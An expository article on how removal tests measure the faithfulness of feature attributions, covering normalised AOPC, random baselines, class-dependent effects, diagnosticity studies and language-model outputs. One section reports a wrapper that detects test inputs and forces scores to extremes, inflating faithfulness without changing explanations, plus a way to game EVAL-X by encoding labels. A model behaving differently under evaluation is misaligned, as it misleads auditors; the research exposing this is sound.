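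Long inputs hide ranking errors in another way. Suppose one word causes the whole confidence drop of 0.80, and an attribution ranks it fifth instead of first. In a ten-word text, the AOPC falls from 0.80 to 0.48. In a 100-word text, it falls only to 0.768, because the word has been removed in 96 of the 100 steps. For long texts, it is therefore better to stop the curve early, at about the number of words a reader would see in an explanation.

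### Every model has its own limits

Testers often use AOPC to compare models as well as explanations. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025) found eleven studies in leading venues that compare models this way. They use four small models to show why this fails. Each model takes four yes-or-no features and has a score of 1 when all four are present.

| Model's score | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
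|---|---|---|
| 0.2a + 0.3b + 0.1c + 0.4d | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.1b + 0.7c + 0.2d | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.7(a or b) + 0.3(c or d) | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| 0.7(a and b) + 0.3(c and d) | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The first two models are linear, so their correct attributions are known. A perfect explanation scores 0.75 for the first and 0.90 for the second, and the scores differ only because the second model relies mostly on one feature. The last two models differ in how they combine features. The worst ranking for the "and" model scores 0.65, which is higher than the score of the best possible ranking for the "or" model.

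Trained language models vary as much in the highest AOPC they can reach. On short Yelp reviews, the limit was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would be close to the limit for the first model and poor for the second. The same objection applies to Tropeano and colleagues' comparison of compressed and original models.

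Edin and colleagues rescale the score for each input:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

A perfect explanation of either linear model now scores 1. (The equation printed in the paper subtracts the highest value in the numerator, which would give scores from −1 to 0. The paper's algorithm subtracts the lowest, as here.)

Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of removal. Twelve words can be removed in about 479 million orders, but only 4,096 different sets of words can be missing, so a tester who stores the model's outputs needs no more than 4,096 runs. Each extra word doubles that number. For longer texts, beam search builds orders one feature at a time and keeps only the best B partial orders at each step. The search is done once for each limit and needs about B × N² model runs in total, where N is the number of features.

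A narrow beam can miss the limit when features matter only together. In the "or" model, removing any single feature changes nothing. A beam of size 1 might therefore start with c, continue with d because that lowers the score by 0.3, and finish with an AOPC of 0.40. The true maximum of 0.60 requires removing a and b first. Edin and colleagues suggest doubling the beam size B until the limits stop changing. A beam of 5 was enough for four of their five datasets, but the news articles in AG News needed 1,000. They suspect interactions between words are the reason. A normalised score above 1 shows that the beam was too narrow.

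Computing the limits for BERT with a beam size of 5 took about a minute for a text of 100 features and about ten minutes for one of 512 tokens on an A100 graphics processor. The limits don't depend on the attribution method, so the tester needs to compute them only once for each model and dataset.

Edin and colleagues then compared rankings before and after normalisation, using eight attribution methods and twelve models. In this table of rank correlations, 1 means that normalisation left the order unchanged:

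| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Methods, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Normalisation changed the ranking of the models much more than the ranking of the attribution methods, except for sufficiency on SNLI. A tester who compares explanations of one model can therefore usually skip normalisation. The ranking of methods can still change slightly, because each input has its own limits and normalisation changes how much that input contributes to the average.

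Large differences between models remained. On Yelp, the best attribution method had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for BERT and 0.44 for RoBERTa, both trained on IMDB. Edin and colleagues suspect that the RoBERTa model violates assumptions shared by most attribution methods, such as independence between features, but they did not test this.

The chance score also still differs between models after normalisation. A random order averages an AOPC of 0.417 on the "or" model and 0.833 on the "and" model, which become 0.33 and 0.67 when normalised. A normalised score of 0.5 is therefore better than chance on the first model and worse than chance on the second, so the tester still needs a random baseline.

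### Random baselines and significance

The test in *ICE* keeps the top 20% of an input's tokens and measures how much of the prediction survives:

retention = ( s(kept tokens) − s(empty input) ) / ( s(x) − s(empty input) )

Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.78 for "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", 0.72 when only "gorgeous" and "seductive" remain, and 0.50 for an empty input. The two words preserve 0.22 of the 0.28 gain over the empty input, so the retention is 0.79. The tester then repeats the measurement with 50 random word sets of the same size, using the same removal method. If the explanation has higher retention than 46 of them, its win rate is 92%.

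A randomisation test turns this into a p-value, the probability of doing at least this well by chance. With M random sets,

p = (1 + number of random sets that do at least as well) / (M + 1)

For the film review, p = 5/51 = 0.098, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold despite the high win rate. With 50 draws, an explanation has to beat at least 49 of the random sets to get below 0.05, and ties count as losses.

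Ties also affect the win rate. If a tester keeps one word of a five-word sentence, a fifth of the random draws will pick the same word as the explanation. Because ties count as losses, a randomly chosen explanation has an expected win rate of 40%. Counting each tie as half a win raises it to 50%.

The main experiments covered seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, two attribution methods and four English datasets, with 500 texts from each. They compared deletion of the other tokens with retrieval infill, which replaces them with passages from other texts in the dataset, after filtering out words that reveal the class. These are some of the win rates for attention:

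| Model and dataset | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, IMDB | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Mistral, AG News | 51.7% | 42.7% |

The gap of 44 percentage points in the first row is the largest in the study. The median difference over the 21 combinations of model and short-text dataset was 1.7 points in favour of deletion. Gradient attributions for the same model and dataset as the first row scored 83.7% under deletion and 83.4% under infill, so the large gap moves attention from first place under deletion to a distant second under infill.

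With deletion, 18 of the 56 English combinations had a win rate below 50%, which *ICE* counts as worse than random. Fourteen of them used gradient attributions. Nine of the 18 were within five points of 50% and may not be worse than random, since the published bootstrap intervals, calculated by repeatedly resampling the data, extend up to 5.5 points on either side. Some results are clear failures, such as attention for GPT-2 on French reviews, which had a win rate of 15.8%, with a 95% interval from 11.2% to 20.4%.

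The wording of the prompt can matter even more than the removal method. Across three prompts for e-SNLI, GPT-2's win rate for gradient attributions ranged from 14.7% to 68.6%. Its accuracy on this three-class task was between 31% and 34%, close to chance, so there may have been no stable reasoning to explain.

A separate experiment on BERT shows why raw scores should be tested for significance, and also how such a test can mislead. LIME scored 0.617 on SST-2, with 11.4% of results significant, while gradient attributions scored only 0.519 on IMDB, with 57.4% significant. Seventeen of the 20 combinations had no significant results. The experiment used 100 random draws, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/101, or 0.0099. To correct for testing many texts, *ICE* uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which requires smaller p-values when few texts have low ones. At its 10% setting, at least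 50 of 500 texts would have to reach 0.0099 for any to count as significant. If the published rates include this correction, a rate between 0% and 10% was impossible, and some of the zeros may reflect too few draws.

Fifty random sets take about 50 times as much computation as a single measurement. A tester who only wants to compare two attribution methods can avoid much of this computation by subtracting their scores on each input and computing an interval for the average difference. Subtracting on each input helps because scores usually vary far more between inputs than between methods. If method A produces drops of 0.10, 0.40 and 0.70 on three texts and method B produces 0.08, 0.37 and 0.66, separate intervals would overlap almost completely, although A's drop is larger on every text. The random baseline is still necessary for judging whether either method is any good.

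### Averages across classes

An average over a dataset can combine a class where the test works with one where it doesn't. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, tested five attribution methods on two networks and four sets of time series. They sampled 300 series per class and replaced 2% of the time points at a time, up to half of each series. Their class-adjusted score subtracts a penalty from the average degradation score. With two classes and the penalty at full strength,

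adjusted score = average − ½ |class 1 average − class 0 average|

When both classes have the same number of inputs, this is simply the lower of the two class averages. The other average then follows from the published figures. For occlusion on the InceptionTime network, with zeros as the replacement, the results are:

| Dataset | Average | Lower class | Higher class |
|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.411 |
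| FordB | 0.103 | 0.015 | 0.191 |
| Wafer | 0.278 | 0.016 | 0.540 |

In each dataset, nearly all of the score comes from one class. Baer and colleagues suggest that the networks associate some replacement values with a particular class, much as a classifier may take blackened pixels as evidence for a black cat. They say this may explain an earlier result in *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI* (Schlegel and Keim, 2023), which tested 16 ways of altering time series. On most datasets, none changed more than 60% of the predicted labels.

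The mix of classes can therefore determine the average. In Wafer's full test set, 11% of the series belong to one class and 89% to the other. The average was 0.278 with equal sampling from each class, but it would have been about 0.07 or 0.48 with the full test set's proportions, depending on which class has the higher score. The overall score may differ between two test sets only because their class mixes differ.

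Scores could also differ between classes because the attributions really are better for one class. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) investigates this with eight artificial datasets. Each series had 150 time points of random noise with one pattern added at a random position: a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a trend. The pattern was twice as strong in class 1 as in class 0 in four of the datasets, and twice as long in the other four. With artificial data, the researchers could compare the degradation score with a direct measure of how well the attributions located the pattern.

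The direct measure was higher for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, while the degradation score was higher for class 0 in six. For example, occlusion on a ResNet, tested with sine waves of different strengths, had direct scores of 0.308 for class 0 and 0.681 for class 1. Its degradation scores, with zeros as the replacement, were 0.561 for class 0 and 0.231 for class 1. Across datasets and classes, the average rank correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.291.

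This is a serious warning about comparing classes, but it doesn't show that the degradation score was wrong. An attribution scores better on the direct measure if it covers the whole pattern, although a network may need only part of it. Šimić and colleagues make this objection to similar tests, and Baer and colleagues acknowledge that a network can detect a level shift from its edges alone. In the datasets with patterns of different lengths, Baer and colleagues also replaced 30 points in class 0 and 60 in class 1, which could by itself produce a difference between the classes. This problem doesn't affect the datasets with patterns of different strengths, where they replaced 60 points in both classes.

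### Combining size and consistency

Scores can vary just as much within a class. Suppose one attribution method has a degradation score of 0.20 on every input, and another has 0.80 on a quarter of the inputs and zero on the rest. Both average 0.20, but only the first is useful for explaining an arbitrary prediction.

The Consistency-Magnitude-Index of Šimić and colleagues combines two measures to capture this difference. The decaying degradation score measures the gap between the two removal orders, with more weight on early steps. The perturbation effect size measures how consistently an attribution method separates important from unimportant features across the dataset. Šimić and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods with 23 ways of altering the input, on five network architectures. No attribution method or alteration was best for every model and dataset. The size of the altered regions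 mattered less than what replaced them.

Their procedure therefore uses several removal methods and gives more weight to those that suit the model and dataset. The weighting needs care, because Baer and colleagues found that the replacements with the strongest average results often had the largest differences between classes. A single index is convenient for choosing an attribution method, but testers should publish both components, since a middling value can come from large effects on a few inputs or small effects on nearly all.

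### A reporting checklist

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. It asks for the exact output explained, the definition of a feature, the baseline, and the number of samples and random seeds, among other things. A removal test needs some further details:

| Report | Details |
|---|---|
| Output | The class held fixed, and whether the score is a probability, a logit or log-odds |
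| Ranking | Signed or absolute attributions, which can leave very different features in the input, as Cai and colleagues show |
| Amount removed | Step size, stopping point, and the rule for computing the area |
| Removal method | The replacement values, results from a second method, and the distance between original and altered inputs |
| Curves | Both removal orders, with the average starting confidence |
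| Comparison across models | Normalised scores, with the beam size and evidence that the limits were stable |
| Random baseline | Number of draws, how they match the explanation in size and shape, and the treatment of ties |
| Uncertainty | Intervals over inputs, paired differences between methods, and any correction for multiple tests |
| Classes | Scores and numbers of inputs for each predicted class, and the share that never flip |
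| Language models | The full prompt, and results for at least one rewording |

A report can give most of this in a few sentences, as in this invented example for a sentiment classifier: "Masking the top 10% of words by signed attribution lowered the predicted class's probability from 0.91 to 0.60 on average, a drop of 0.31 (95% interval 0.28 to 0.34). Masking the same number of random words, averaged over 100 draws per text, lowered it by 0.09. Masking the top words lowered it by 0.45 for the 500 texts predicted positive and by 0.17 for the 500 predicted negative. Deleting them instead lowered it by 0.26 overall."

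## Checking whether the measures can be trusted

A random baseline and a confidence interval can show that a score is unlikely to be luck, but not that a higher score means a more faithful explanation. To check that, researchers need pairs of explanations in which one is known to be better, but nobody knows the true explanation for ordinary models. Researchers therefore either compare explanations that very probably differ in quality, or build models whose reasoning they know.

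### Real attributions against random ones

Chan and colleagues took the first route, in what they believed was the first attempt to quantify how well a faithfulness measure works. They started from an example in which sufficiency and the flip fraction disagreed about how to rank four attributions for the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Sufficiency ranked LIME last and word omission, which scores each word by the confidence drop when that word alone is removed, first. The flip fraction reversed those two positions, so a tester who used only one of the measures would have picked the explanation that the other rated worst.

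To decide which measure to believe, they defined the diagnosticity of a measure F. For two explanations u and v of the same prediction,

diagnosticity of F = P( F prefers u to v | u is more faithful than v )

A perfect measure scores 100%, and one that assigns values at random scores 50%. The definition requires pairs in which u is more faithful than v. Chan and colleagues instead used pairs in which this is very likely, taking u from a real attribution method and giving every word in v a random score between 0 and 1. They prove that if the assumption that u is more faithful is wrong with probability ε, the estimate is off by at most ε.

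For each pair they drew a text and one of six attribution methods at random. The six were LIME, word omission, and two versions each of the plain gradient and integrated gradients. They made 8,000 pairs for each combination of model and dataset. The models were BERT and a smaller convolutional network (CNN), and the datasets were film-review sentences (SST), full film reviews (IMDB) and news articles (AG News). Two of the six measures correlate the word scores with the model's probabilities, one by removing each word singly and the other, monotonicity, by adding words in order of importance. The averages over the three datasets were:

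| Measure | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Model runs per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5.0 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5.0 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87.1 |
| Correlation | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87.1 |
| Flip fraction | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39.4 |
| Flip after removing the top word | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1.0 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The case for these measures depends as much on computation as on accuracy. Monotonicity was nearly as good on average and was the best measure on SST for both models, but it needed about 17 times as many model runs.

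The 8% for single-word flips is far below chance because the estimate counts ties as failures. A flip after one removal is either 1 or 0, and usually neither the real attribution nor the random one flips the label. If a tie counted as half a success, the figure for BERT would be at most 54%. (The real attribution wins 8.1% of the pairs, and even if it never lost, the remaining 91.9% would add 46%.) So the measure is close to useless on single predictions, but it doesn't favour random explanations. The flip fraction does better, but Chan and colleagues note that it works less well when the model is biased towards one class, because some labels then rarely flip.

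Even comprehensiveness, which had the best result, scored random numbers above a real attribution in almost a quarter of the pairs. That error rate is high for anyone who wants to check a single explanation. Averaging over many texts reduces the errors, but with enough texts almost any sensible measure can distinguish a working method from noise. Choosing between two real methods is a harder and more common task, and diagnosticity against random scores is weak evidence that a measure can do it.

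The "faithful" explanation in each pair is also only presumed to be faithful. Chan and colleagues argue that ε must be small because real methods draw on the model's behaviour and random scores do not. But a method can draw on the model's behaviour and still represent it wrongly. In *ICE*'s experiments, gradient attributions often did worse than random word sets. Those results also come from a removal test, so they can't settle whether the attributions or the test failed, but they make it harder to assume that ε is small. Chan and colleagues suggest using transparent models, such as linear regression, in future work.

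### Models edited to have a known reason

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, edit models to establish which explanations are faithful, instead of presuming it. They study explanations that language models write in words, for which random text would not be a useful test. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they edit one copy of a model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies answer "No", but for different reasons, so "Rihanna is a researcher" is a faithful explanation for the first copy and an unfaithful one for the second.

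The researchers' main editing method puts the new fact in the prompt. They wrote most of the explanations to match the edits. They tested the measures on fact-checking, analogies, counting objects and questions that need several steps, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Several of the measures damage the model's written reasoning and test whether its answer changes. Early answering cuts the reasoning short, adding mistakes corrupts it, and the filler-token test replaces it with dots. Paraphrasing rewords it, and if the explanation is faithful, the answer should stay the same.

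Each of these measures has a binary version, which records whether the answer changes, and a continuous version based on the confidence drop. These are the diagnosticity scores for Qwen on two of the tasks:

| Measure | Fact-checking, binary | Fact-checking, continuous | Counting, binary | Counting, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.030 | 0.752 | 0.082 | 0.468 |
| Filler tokens | 0.008 | 0.824 | 0.047 | 0.432 |
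| Adding mistakes | 0.074 | 0.493 | 0.150 | 0.579 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.278 | 0.561 | 0.186 | 0.609 |

The continuous version scored higher in all 16 comparisons of measure and task, and Zaman and Srivastava conclude that continuous measures are generally more diagnostic. But the gap is suspiciously large. By their stated rule a tie counts as 0.5, so a binary measure that nearly always ties should score close to 0.5. A score of 0.008 would mean that it ranked the unfaithful explanation higher almost every time. Much more likely, the printed scores count ties as zero. If so, counting ties as 0.5 could raise a binary score to as much as 0.5 plus half the printed value. The continuous version would still certainly be ahead in seven of the 16 comparisons, including the two large gaps in fact-checking. The other nine would depend on how often the binary version ranked the wrong explanation higher.

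Continuous scores were also erratic. On fact-checking, filler tokens scored 0.824 with Qwen but 0.280 with Gemma, so with Gemma the measure usually rated the other copy's explanation as more faithful. Zaman and Srivastava call filler tokens the best measure overall. Its average of 0.58 for Qwen fits that claim, but its average over both models is 0.49, no better than guessing. Only paraphrasing scored above 0.5 for both models on every task, and it beat chance by a statistically significant margin in five of the eight cases. Zaman and Srivastava suspect that truncated reasoning is a strange input, so the confidence drop is partly a reaction to broken text.

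The method depends on the edits working. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava measured whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to its own explanation than to the other copy's. For fact-checking it nearly always did, but for the analogies it did so less than half the time, perhaps because the edits contradicted well-known facts about capital cities. The "known" answer is therefore doubtful for the analogies. Fact-checking gives the cleanest evidence, but even there the measures that work differ between the two models.

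### Models built with known reasoning

Training a network on artificial data doesn't guarantee that evaluators know how it makes its decisions either. *AttributionLab* describes a network that reached 100% accuracy on a dataset whose labels depended on objects at the centre and at the edge of each image, but had learned to use only the objects at the edge. An evaluator who assumed that it used both would have marked correct attributions as wrong.

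The remedy is to set the network's weights by hand. In the main experiment, the network decides which of several colours covers the most pixels. For a colour with red, green and blue values R, G and B, it contains a detector

C = max( 0, match_R + match_G + match_B − 2 )

where each match is 1 if the pixel has exactly that value and 0 otherwise. The detector gives 1 only when all three values match. Later layers count the detections, so every pixel in a coloured patch matters, and all of them matter equally.

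This construction also lets researchers control whether unfamiliar inputs affect the network. In one version, the network ignores unfamiliar colours. In the other, an unfamiliar colour activates extra channels with random connections to the counting layers, which imitates the unpredictable behaviour of a trained network. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure's ordering of attribution methods and the true ordering. Sensitivity-N compares the summed attributions of a set of pixels with the effect of removing those pixels.

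| Network | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores unfamiliar colours | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Reacts unpredictably to them | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

This is the most direct evidence that strange inputs make removal tests less reliable, since nothing else differs between the rows. When the model reacted unpredictably, the insertion test gave almost no information about which methods were better.

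The low figures in the first row need another explanation. Part of it may be that the true ordering scores an attribution by how closely its values match the relevant pixels, while insertion and deletion use only the order of the pixels. Suppose ten pixels are equally relevant and an attribution gives one of them 1, the other nine 0.1 and the background 0. The ranking would be perfect under a deletion test, but the values cover only 1.9 of the 10 units of relevance, so the F1 score used for the true ordering would be 0.32. Sensitivity-N also uses the values, which is consistent with its higher correlation. The hand-built network is small and recognises colours, and it is unclear how well the figures carry over to trained networks or to text.

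Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tested four measures on decision trees, whose predictions anyone can follow from the root to a leaf. The measures were area over the perturbation curve, faithfulness correlation, its single-feature version and infidelity. They trained one tree on 50,000 artificial images of circles, squares and crosses on a black background, and another on similar images with photographed textures as the background. For each of 2,000 test images, the explanation consisted of the pixels the tree used, weighted by how much each split had helped in training. They reasoned that this explanation was perfect, so each measure should give it a perfect score. The best measure was 30% away from a perfect score, and they concluded that none of the four is reliable enough for real use.

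That conclusion is too strong, because a perfect explanation need not get a perfect score. Edin and colleagues showed that the highest possible area over the perturbation curve depends on the model. Removal tests can also miss a pixel that a tree used. If the tree splits on whether a pixel is brighter than 0.5 and the pixel's value is 0.2, replacing it with black changes neither the path nor the prediction, so every removal test that uses black would score the pixel as irrelevant. And a split that helped a great deal over the whole training set may hardly affect one particular image. The experiment does show that these measures do not identify "the features the model looked at", which is how many users would interpret an attribution.

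### Whether a measure agrees with itself

A measure can't be valid if it isn't reliable, and reliability can be tested without knowing the true explanation. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed their tests from psychology, where researchers check whether different examiners rank the same people alike. Here each image acts as an examiner that ranks the attribution methods. Krippendorff's alpha summarises the agreement:

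α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

It is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable.

Tomsett and colleagues used one convolutional network with 86% accuracy on the 10,000 test photographs of CIFAR-10. They compared four attribution methods and an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in a photograph without using the network. They replaced up to 100 of each photograph's 1,024 pixels with either the average colour or random colours.

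| Measure | Average colour, with edge detector | Average colour, without | Random colours, with edge detector | Random colours, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area over the curve, top pixels first | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Area over the curve, lowest pixels first | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Correlation over single pixels | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

No value comes near 0.65, and the highest is partly due to the edge detector, which was easy to rank consistently. A low alpha doesn't prove that the measure is at fault. One method may be more faithful on photographs of frogs and another on photographs of ships, and then even a perfect measure would rank them differently from image to image. But with values this low, a method's average score can't be used as a guide to which explanation to trust for the next image.

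Comparing removal orders gives a stronger reason to doubt the measures. When removed pixels were replaced by the average colour, gradient times input was the best method if the top-ranked pixels were removed first and the worst if the lowest-ranked were. The edge detector was among the best in the second case. Tomsett and colleagues attribute this partly to the replacement colour. An edge detector gives low scores to large areas of flat colour, and replacing them with the average colour removes little information that the network uses. The network was also more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, which left little room for its confidence to rise when pixels with negative scores were removed.

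They also correlated the measures with each other across images. The area over the curve with the top pixels removed first had a correlation of 0.00 to 0.34 with the single-pixel measure, depending on the attribution method. The areas for the two removal orders had a correlation of 0.11 to 0.77 with each other. A positive correlation here means the two tests tend to disagree about which images have good scores, because a high area is good when the top pixels are removed first and bad when the lowest are removed first. The most likely reason is that some predictions collapse whichever pixels are removed, which is the problem the degradation score corrects for.

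These results come from one network, and Tomsett and colleagues present them as showing that such measures can be unreliable, not that they always are. Checks of this kind can also disagree. According to Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, Hedström and colleagues applied a related set of conditions to ten measures and found that pixel flipping did best, although it is closely related to the measure Tomsett and colleagues had judged unreliable.

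### Explanations that win by definition

Some attribution methods do well on a measure because they compute the same thing. Word omission gives word i the score

φ_i = p_c(x) − p_c(x without word i)

which is the comprehensiveness of an explanation containing only that word. On a test that removes one word, no other method can beat it. With two classes and a threshold of 0.5, it can't lose on single-word flips either, because if any one removal changes the label, the removal with the largest drop does. Such a win shows that the attribution and the test share a definition of importance, and it leaves open whether the definition is a good one. For the review in which either "worthy" or "superb" is enough, both words would get a score of zero.

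Word omission, one of the six methods on the "faithful" side in Chan and colleagues' comparison, did not help comprehensiveness enough to explain its win. If word omission had beaten random scores every time, the other five methods would still have done so in about 72% of pairs with BERT. LIME also learns from altered inputs, and if it too had won every time, the four gradient-based versions would still have won in about 65%. Comprehensiveness therefore detects something in attributions that does not come from its own definition.

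It is possible to go further and search directly for the words with the best score. Hase and colleagues (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, gave each method a budget of about 1,000 model runs per explanation. Their best search starts from ten random word sets, swaps one word at a time and keeps a swap if it improves the score. On 500 short film-review sentences they could also try every possible set. For models with ordinary training the results were:

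| Method | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.020 | 0.524 |
| Random sets, keeping the best | −0.009 | 0.561 |
| Search by swapping words | −0.009 | 0.563 |
| Every possible set | −0.009 | 0.563 |

A random search that drew sets of words and kept the one with the best score outperformed LIME on both measures. Each measure had its own search, so the chosen words can differ between the columns. When the models had also trained on masked texts, the best possible comprehensiveness fell to 0.493, so part of the ordinary models' higher score probably came from their reaction to unfamiliar inputs.

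### Raising the score without a better explanation

Goodhart's law is commonly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be ...". *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) applies it to leaderboards of explanation methods. Researchers may show that a score tracks quality in existing methods, but once others design new methods to raise that score, the evidence no longer covers the methods in use, and the score's validity can "wear off". The same objection applies to the diagnosticity figures, which describe LIME, word omission and gradients. They give no reason to expect 77% to hold for explanations that a search has optimized for comprehensiveness.

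Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, raised the scores without touching the explanations at all. They trained a detector to tell whether an input is an intact text, the highlighted words alone, or the text without those words. A wrapper around the classifier then acts on the result:

1. For an intact text, return the classifier's own output.
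2. For the highlighted words alone, give the predicted class a probability of 1.
3. For the remaining words, give it a probability of 0.

Users who enter ordinary reviews get almost exactly the same predictions and explanations as before. On film reviews, comprehensiveness changed as follows:

| Explanation | Original classifier | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
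| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Random words with the wrapper scored far higher than LIME without it. The wrapper can bring the combined score on the two standard measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, close to its limit. Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness cancels the starting probability and leaves p_c(x_R) − p_c(x∖R), which can't exceed 1. With LIME on a set of yes-or-no questions, the wrapper raised this difference from 0.16 to 1.00.

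The wrapper changes the model, so it doesn't affect a researcher who is comparing several explanations of one unmodified model. It matters when a company reports how faithful its own model's explanations are, or when a benchmark compares models. An auditor could try a removal method that the developer did not expect, since the wrapper's detector has to recognise the altered inputs. Tests that use a separate model can also be gamed. Hsia and colleagues studied EVAL-X, which passes the highlighted words to an independent model trained on randomly masked texts. An explanation can score perfectly on EVAL-X by using its choice of words as a code for the label.

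### When optimising the score is legitimate

Searching for the best score can be legitimate. Hsia and colleagues argue that progress on a well-designed benchmark should at least produce something useful, so if high scores are worthless, the benchmark is at fault. Shanklin and colleagues add that each measure tests a particular claim about the model, and that someone has to justify that claim for the intended use. Suppose a tool displays the statement "With only these five words, the model would still be at least 90% confident." Searching for five such words is the right way to build the tool, and running the model on them and getting at least 90% confidence proves the statement.

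The proof covers only that statement. The prediction might not change if the five words were removed, since other words may provide the same evidence, and the model may not have relied on those five when given the whole text. The proof also holds only for the removal method used in the search. The wrapper fails for a related reason. Its scores are accurate for the masked texts, but users want to know about the intact ones.

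A score used to search for an explanation is not independent evidence for the explanation it finds. If a developer chooses words by sufficiency with mask tokens, an evaluator can measure their comprehensiveness, or repeat the sufficiency test with the other words deleted instead of masked. The developer should also report how many candidate explanations the search tried, and the random baseline should get the same number of attempts. On the short film reviews, a single random word set would have been very easy to outscore, but the best of a thousand was nearly unbeatable.

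## Applying the measures to models that generate text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, much as a classifier does for its classes. But the vocabulary may have 50,000 entries or more, and many of them mean nearly the same thing. The measures translate as follows:

| Measure | Explaining the next token | Explaining a whole passage |
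|---|---|---|
| Confidence drop | Fall in the original token's probability or log-probability | Fall in the original passage's log-probability |
| Entropy change | Entropy over the vocabulary | Average entropy over the positions in the passage |
| Flip | A different token comes first | The model writes a different passage |

For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the maximum entropy is about 10.8 nats. As with unbalanced classes, the model's average output is a better reference than the uniform distribution, because a language model with no evidence still gives common words higher probability than rare ones.

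### When "big" becomes "large"

Suppose a model continues the text "Next to the mouse, the elephant looked very", and its vocabulary has only four words. The figures in this example are invented.

| | big | large | old | tired | Drop for "big" | Entropy change | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.08 | | | |
| "very" masked | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.09 | +0.002 | yes |
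| "elephant" masked | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 | +0.122 | no |

Masking "very" in the input changes the predicted next word from "big" to "large", which hardly changes the meaning. Masking "elephant" leaves "big" as the top prediction, although the model now gives much less probability to words about size. A flip count therefore wrongly ranks "very" as more important than "elephant", and the confidence drop is nearly the same for both. If the tester adds the probabilities of "big" and "large" before measuring the drop, it is 0 for "very" and 0.35 for "elephant". The tester has to decide which words count as synonyms before seeing the results, and the choice depends on context, since "big brother" and "large brother" mean different things.

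Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *SyntaxShap*, avoid the need for a synonym list by tracking the K most probable words. If y_1 to y_K are the top words for the original text x, and x′ is the altered text, then for each text

divergence at K = Σ_{k=1}^{K} [ p(y_k | x) − p(y_k | x′) ]

accuracy at K = share of the original top K words that are still in the top K

They average both over the dataset, and chose K = 10 because most sentences have several suitable endings. In the example, with K = 2, masking "very" gives a divergence of 0 and an accuracy of 1, while masking "elephant" gives a divergence of 0.35 and an accuracy of 0.5. However, the top ten can also contain opposites, such as "good" and "terrible" after "The film was". A shift from one to the other would cancel out in the divergence, just as a shift between synonyms does.

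Amara and colleagues keep the top-ranked half of the words and hide the rest, so this is a sufficiency test and a lower divergence is better. Their own attribution method, SyntaxShap, averages the effect of adding a word to sets of other words, using only sets that fit the sentence's grammatical structure. These are some of the divergences at 10:

| Attribution | GPT-2, general statements | GPT-2, story sentences | Mistral 7B, general statements | Mistral 7B, story sentences |
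|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.572 | 0.578 | 0.711 | 0.657 |
| Removing one word at a time | 0.257 | 0.253 | 0.760 | 0.705 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.283 | 0.284 | 0.786 | 0.723 |
| SyntaxShap | 0.350 | 0.357 | 0.638 | 0.612 |

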